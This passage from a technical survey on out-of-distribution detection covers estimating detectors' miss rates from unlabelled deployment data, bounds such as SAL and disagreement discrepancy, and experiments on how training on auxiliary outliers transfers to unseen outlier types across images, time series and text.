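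Suppose 10% of inputs are outliers, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detector flags 12% of inputs. False alarms account for 4.5 of those 12 percentage points. The other 7.5 points are outliers the detector caught, out of a possible 10, so it misses 25% of outliers. This calculation requires no assumption about how the test outliers relate to the auxiliary ones.

Estimating the miss rate this way takes a lot of data when outliers are rare. With 10,000 deployed inputs, 10% of them outliers, and 10,000 held-out ID inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If only 1% of deployed inputs are outliers, the margin grows to about 62 points, and reducing it to 6 takes a million inputs of each kind. Small changes in the ID data can also bias the estimate. If the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 6% since the developer measured it, a miss rate estimated at 25% in the 10% case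 is actually 34%.

Without knowing $\pi$, the developer has one equation with two unknowns. In the example it reduces to $\pi\,(0.95-M_O)=0.07$, which many pairs satisfy:

| Outlier share | 7.4% | 8% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0% | 7.5% | 25% | 60% | 81% | 88% |

If the detector flags exactly 5% of inputs, there may be no outliers, or there may be any number of them and the detector misses 95% of them.

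The rest of the data can narrow this down. Let $T(B)$ be the share of deployed inputs in some region $B$. ID data alone contribute $(1-\pi)P_I(B)$, so

$$\pi\;\ge\;1-\frac{T(B)}{P_I(B)} .$$

In the running example, ID data come from $N(0,1)$, and 10% of deployed inputs are outliers from $N(2.5,1)$. Only 14.3% of deployed inputs fall below −1, compared with 15.9% of ID data, so the outlier share is at least 9.98%. The detector that flags $x>1.645$ flags 5% of ID data and 12.5% of deployed inputs, so its miss rate is at least 19.5%, close to the true rate of 19.6%.

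The estimate is this accurate because hardly any outliers lie below −1. In general, a lower limit on the outlier share gives only a lower limit on the miss rate. If a further 10% of deployed inputs were outliers that look exactly like ID data, all of these counts would stay the same, but the true miss rate would be 57%. Only labels can distinguish these two cases. In the first example, one accepted input in 35 is a missed outlier, so a person who labels 1,000 accepted inputs should find about 28. If outliers make up 1% of inputs, that person should find fewer than three.

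### Outliers filtered from unlabelled data

Developers can also train on the unlabelled inputs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) introduces a method called SAL, which first uses a filtering score to pick likely outliers from the unlabelled "wild" data, then uses them to train a binary classifier that detects outliers. The paper gives one error guarantee for how well the filter separates outliers from the rest of the wild data and another for how well the classifier learns.

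A short argument shows how errors in the two steps add up. Suppose the filter selects a share $q$ of the wild data and leaves out a share $e$ of the outliers. Let $M_C(h)$ be the share of selected inputs that the final detector $h$ accepts. An outlier that $h$ accepts was either left out by the filter or is among the selected inputs that $h$ accepts, so

$$M_O(h)\;\le\;e+\frac{q}{\pi}\,M_C(h).$$

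This is the coverage bound with the density ratio limited to $q/\pi$ and an uncovered mass of $e$. If the filter performs like the detector in the first example, it selects $q=12\%$ of the inputs and leaves out $e=25\%$ of the outliers, so $M_O(h)\le 25\%+1.2\,M_C(h)$.

However, 37.5% of the selected inputs are ID data. A detector that correctly accepts all of them has an $M_C$ of at least 37.5%, which raises the bound to 70%. The developer can measure how often this happens on held-out ID data and subtract that part. The bound then returns to 25% if the detector flags all the selected outliers.

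The remaining 25% is the filter's miss rate, which is as hard to measure as any other miss rate. A guarantee for the filter therefore requires that the outliers differ from the ID data in a way that affects the score, and that there is enough of both kinds of data to detect the difference. But the selected outliers come from $P_O$, so there is no gap between auxiliary and test outliers until a new kind of outlier appears that was absent from the wild data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a dissertation with a chapter on SAL, evaluates the method separately on unseen outlier datasets.

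### Disagreement between detectors

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) also uses unlabelled data from deployment, but for a bound on the error of an ordinary classifier. For a trained classifier $h$ and any other classifier $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h')=\mathrm{err}_T(h,h')-\mathrm{err}_S(h,h'),$$

the rate at which they disagree on target data minus the rate on source data. If $h'$ is the correct labelling rule $f$, this is exactly the increase in error from source to target. The rule $f$ is unknown, so the method trains a critic, a classifier that agrees with $h$ on source data and disagrees with it on target data as much as possible. If the best critic $h^*$ in the class has a discrepancy at least as large as that of $f$, then

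$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\Delta(h,h^*).$$

Checking that condition requires target labels. The argument for it is that the critic is chosen to make $h$ appear inaccurate, whereas the true labels are not. The bound also assumes that training finds a good enough critic, even though the method maximises only a smooth substitute for the disagreement. These two assumptions explain the "almost" in the paper's title. They allow the bound to omit the $\lambda$ term and take the supremum over one classifier instead of two.

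The idea carries over to detection, but with less benefit. Suppose that the source in the running example is half ID data and half auxiliary outliers from $N(4,1)$, while 10% of deployed inputs are outliers. This difference in shares increases the discrepancy. A critic that flags everything disagrees with the detector on 87% of deployed inputs but only 48% of training inputs, so the bound on the error is about 42%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of only 10%. Reweighting the source so that it also contains 10% outliers fixes this. The largest discrepancy among one-sided thresholds is then 3.6 percentage points, which limits the miss rate to 37%. Fang and colleagues' bound gave the same figure, because it also holds $h$ fixed. But reweighting requires knowing the outlier share, and a developer who knows it can calculate the miss rate of 19.6% directly.

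If the share is unknown, a more limited critic is still useful. It searches only among accepted inputs, for a region $B$ that is more common in deployment than in ID data. For any such region,

$$T(B)-P_I(B)=\pi\,\big[P_O(B)-P_I(B)\big]\;\le\;\pi M_O,$$

so the excess is a lower limit on the share of inputs that are missed outliers. If the class contains a critic that singles out all the missed outliers and no ID data, the largest excess equals $\pi M_O$. In the first example, that critic would find an excess of 2.5%, which yields both the outlier share of 10% and the miss rate of 25%.

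This method underestimates the miss rate when outliers overlap with ID data. In the running example, the best region runs from 1.25 to 1.645 and has an excess of 0.35% of inputs, but missed outliers make up 1.96% of inputs. A developer who trusted the critic would infer a miss rate of about 4%, when the true rate is 19.6%.

### Training on one kind of anomaly

Deployment data leave many questions about transfer unanswered, so most of what is known about it comes from experiments in which researchers choose both the auxiliary and the test outliers. Ye and colleagues compare detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies using the relative scoring bias, the difference between the detectors' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. For example, if the test anomalies are trousers and one detector misses 60% of them while the other misses 90%, the bias is 30 percentage points.

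Their theorem gives a number of validation inputs that is enough to estimate this bias to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, assuming that the scores' distribution functions and quantile functions don't change too abruptly. For a share $\alpha$ of anomalies, the number grows as $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\epsilon=\delta=5\%$, it is about five million, half a million of them anomalies. This is far more than necessary, since by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, about 3,500 anomalies are enough to estimate both detection rates to within 2.5 points at fixed thresholds. The formula also contains a ratio of two smoothness constants that should be a product. As printed, rescaling the scores changes the required sample size, even though it has no effect on detection. The validation anomalies have to come from the test distribution, so the theorem helps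 measure transfer but gives no way to predict it.

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class. The baseline, Deep SVDD, trained on 6,000 tops. Deep SAD, a counterpart that uses labelled anomalies, also trained on 600 pictures from another class. Ye and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table lists miss rates and each class's pixel distance from shirts.

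| Test class | Distance from shirts | Tops only | With shirts | With sneakers | With half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0 | 91% | 29% | 89% | 31% |
| Pullovers | 0.01 | 87% | 10% | 87% | 10% |
| Coats | 0.01 | 86% | 8% | 87% | 9% |
| Dresses | 0.04 | 83% | 76% | 84% | 77% |
| Bags | 0.04 | 51% | 62% | 20% | 37% |
| Trousers | 0.06 | 68% | 93% | 69% | 95% |
| Boots | 0.08 | 8% | 71% | 0% | 5% |
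| Sandals | 0.09 | 70% | 74% | 1% | 8% |
| Sneakers | 0.10 | 45% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Training on shirts made pullovers and coats easy to detect, even though the detector was not trained on either, but it raised the miss rate on boots from 8% to 71%. The boots result contradicts the border theory. Under that theory, shirts should mark the border of the ID data because they resemble tops, and a detector that rejects them should also reject boots. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, did little harm to any class and improved detection of footwear and bags.

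Training on the mixed set restored most of the lost detection performance, but not for trousers. The detector missed 95% of them, compared with 69% after training on sneakers alone. Adding shirts to a set of sneakers makes it more diverse in the sense of Yao and colleagues, so trousers are a real example of the error rising when the diversity bound does not.

### Images, time series and text

Li and colleagues tested standard outlier exposure on image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, with auxiliary outliers from 597 classes in the style of Tiny ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six outlier test datasets, which included house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not help with the handwritten digits of MNIST, which Li and colleagues suggest are too unlike natural photographs.

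They also measured a loss of accuracy that none of the bounds include. Under covariate shift, inputs look different but keep their labels, as when a photograph of a truck is blurred. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on such inputs by over 10% across three test sets, one with 15 kinds of corruption and two with photographs of the same classes from other sources. Accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell. A blurred truck is not an outlier, so it doesn't count towards the miss rate, and the false-alarm guarantee covers only the original ID distribution. A detector can therefore satisfy every bound on misses and false alarms while the underlying classifier becomes less accurate.

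Another of their experiments helps separate errors caused by poor transfer from errors on outliers that are simply hard to detect. They trained a linear "oracle" on features of both ID data and test outliers, and treated its remaining error as a limit for any method that uses those features. Even for the largest network they tried, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult set of unseen ImageNet classes was more than five points below 100%. This part of the error would remain even with perfect auxiliary outliers, much like the 19.6% in the running example. Li and colleagues also warn of leakage, because some networks had seen those same outlier classes during pre-training, and their AUROC jumped without a matching rise in classification accuracy. If a benchmark doesn't account for this, the higher AUROC would be mistaken for transfer to unseen outliers.

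Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, deliberately made the training and test outliers differ in their benchmark. It contains 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart signals, sound and body movement. Each dataset serves as ID data in turn, and the others serve as outliers. Outliers are near if they come from the same type of measurement as the ID data and far otherwise. Models tested on near outliers are trained on far ones, and vice versa.

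The table shows FPR95 for the proposed method, HyperTF, which keeps the classes in compact groups on a sphere and can push auxiliary series away from the ID data. The last row adds MixOE, the blending method that did poorly on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Single-channel, near | Single-channel, far | Multi-channel, near | Multi-channel, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary outliers | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
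| Auxiliary outliers | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| Auxiliary outliers and MixOE | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

Auxiliary outliers of the wrong type helped slightly in three of the four settings and hurt in one. The harm came from one group of far outliers in multi-channel series, which collects the types outside the five largest groups. FPR95 rose from 1.32% to 5.55% in that group but fell in the other five. Near auxiliary sets were also smaller and less varied than far ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shift's direction from that of set size. Lunardi and colleagues favour set size as the explanation, since MixOE removed the harm.

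Standard outlier exposure did much worse, although it works well on CIFAR-10. With the softmax score, it missed 72.59% of near outliers on single-channel series and 76.06% on multi-channel series, compared with 66.99% and 62.54% for a classifier trained without outliers. HyperTF's classification score also dropped when it used auxiliary data, from 82.53 to 79.14 on single-channel series.

The text experiments by Hofmann and colleagues varied the amount of auxiliary data. Their model summarises BBC news articles, and the auxiliary texts come from C4, a large collection of web pages. Without auxiliary texts, their detector AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.67% over four outlier datasets. With 10,000 it had 0.11%. Nearly all of the gain came from two collections of articles by other news publishers, where FPR95 fell from 12.88% to 0.05% and from 5.78% to 0.39%. AP-OOD already caught practically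 all Reddit posts and chat dialogues without help. (The version without auxiliary texts still used some to choose its settings, so its 4.67% may be a little flattering.)

Coverage seems to explain this result, because a broad sample of the web probably includes news articles. However, adding texts also adds kinds of text, and the experiment didn't vary the two separately, as Yao and colleagues did for images. The detector also mattered. With the same 10,000 texts, a detector based on relative Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 22.75%. On Reddit posts and dialogues, a simple binary classifier was almost perfect after only eight auxiliary texts. The sampling term for a single threshold with eight examples is 48 percentage points, so a guarantee based on it would not have helped predict this.

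### From varying results to a predictive bound

All four studies show that transfer depends on which outliers a developer trains on, but none tests whether a particular bound predicts the result. A bound could be valid in all these experiments and still rank the auxiliary sets in the wrong order. Testing its predictions would mean calculating its discrepancy, transport distance or coverage term for many pairs of auxiliary and test outliers, and comparing the values with the observed misses. Du's dissertation tabulates a discrepancy value alongside filtering errors and detection results, but it varies the share of outliers, not the kind of auxiliary outlier.

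The distances reported by Ye and colleagues allow a rough version of the test. Across the eight classes other than shirts, the rank correlation between distance from shirts and miss rate is 0.70 after training on shirts. Before that training it is −0.75, because clothes that look unlike shirts also look unlike tops and so are easier to detect. For sneakers, the correlation is 0.70 after training but already 0.54 before. A correlation between distance and miss rate can therefore reflect how hard the test outliers were to detect before training. The change in miss rate is a better measure of transfer, and its rank correlation with distance is 0.78 for shirts and 0.89 for sneakers. Distance from the auxiliary outliers therefore predicted which classes benefited, at least for eight classes in one dataset. However, these are plain pixel distances between classes and don't appear in any of the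 bounds.

Their satellite image results show where a symmetric distance fails to predict transfer. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training on damp grey soil outliers lowered the miss rate on red soil from 33% to 8%, but training on red soil outliers lowered the miss rate on damp grey soil only from 88% to 75%. A symmetric distance between the two outlier classes, such as discrepancy or transport distance, is the same in both directions, so it cannot account for this difference.

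The discrepancy bound is also loose here. The detector trained on red soil missed none of the red soil and 75% of the damp grey soil, so the discrepancy between the two is at least 0.75. The detector trained on damp grey soil is the same type of network and missed 19% of its own training class. The bound on its miss rate for red soil is therefore at least 94%, about the miss rate of random flagging, but it actually missed 8%. Density ratios depend on direction, so a coverage condition could in principle explain why transfer was worse from red soil to damp grey soil than the reverse. Damp grey soil is also much closer to the normal class than red soil is, which fits the border theory, but that theory failed for shirts and boots.

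For transport distance, the most direct test so far is the radius experiment by Wang and colleagues, which didn't support the bound.

Developers can also estimate transfer without a distance measure, by testing a trained detector on several kinds of outlier it never trained on. If the next kind is a random draw from the same source as the $k$ kinds already tested, the chance that it has a higher miss rate than all of them is at most $1/(k+1)$. The detector trained on tops and shirts was tested on eight other classes, and its highest miss rate was 93%, on trousers. Under this assumption, the chance that a ninth class would have a higher miss rate is at most 11%. With 99 kinds tested, the chance would be at most 1%. The random-draw assumption is weak because researchers pick benchmark datasets that are available and familiar, and Hofmann and colleagues note that a large portion of plausible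 outliers remains untested.
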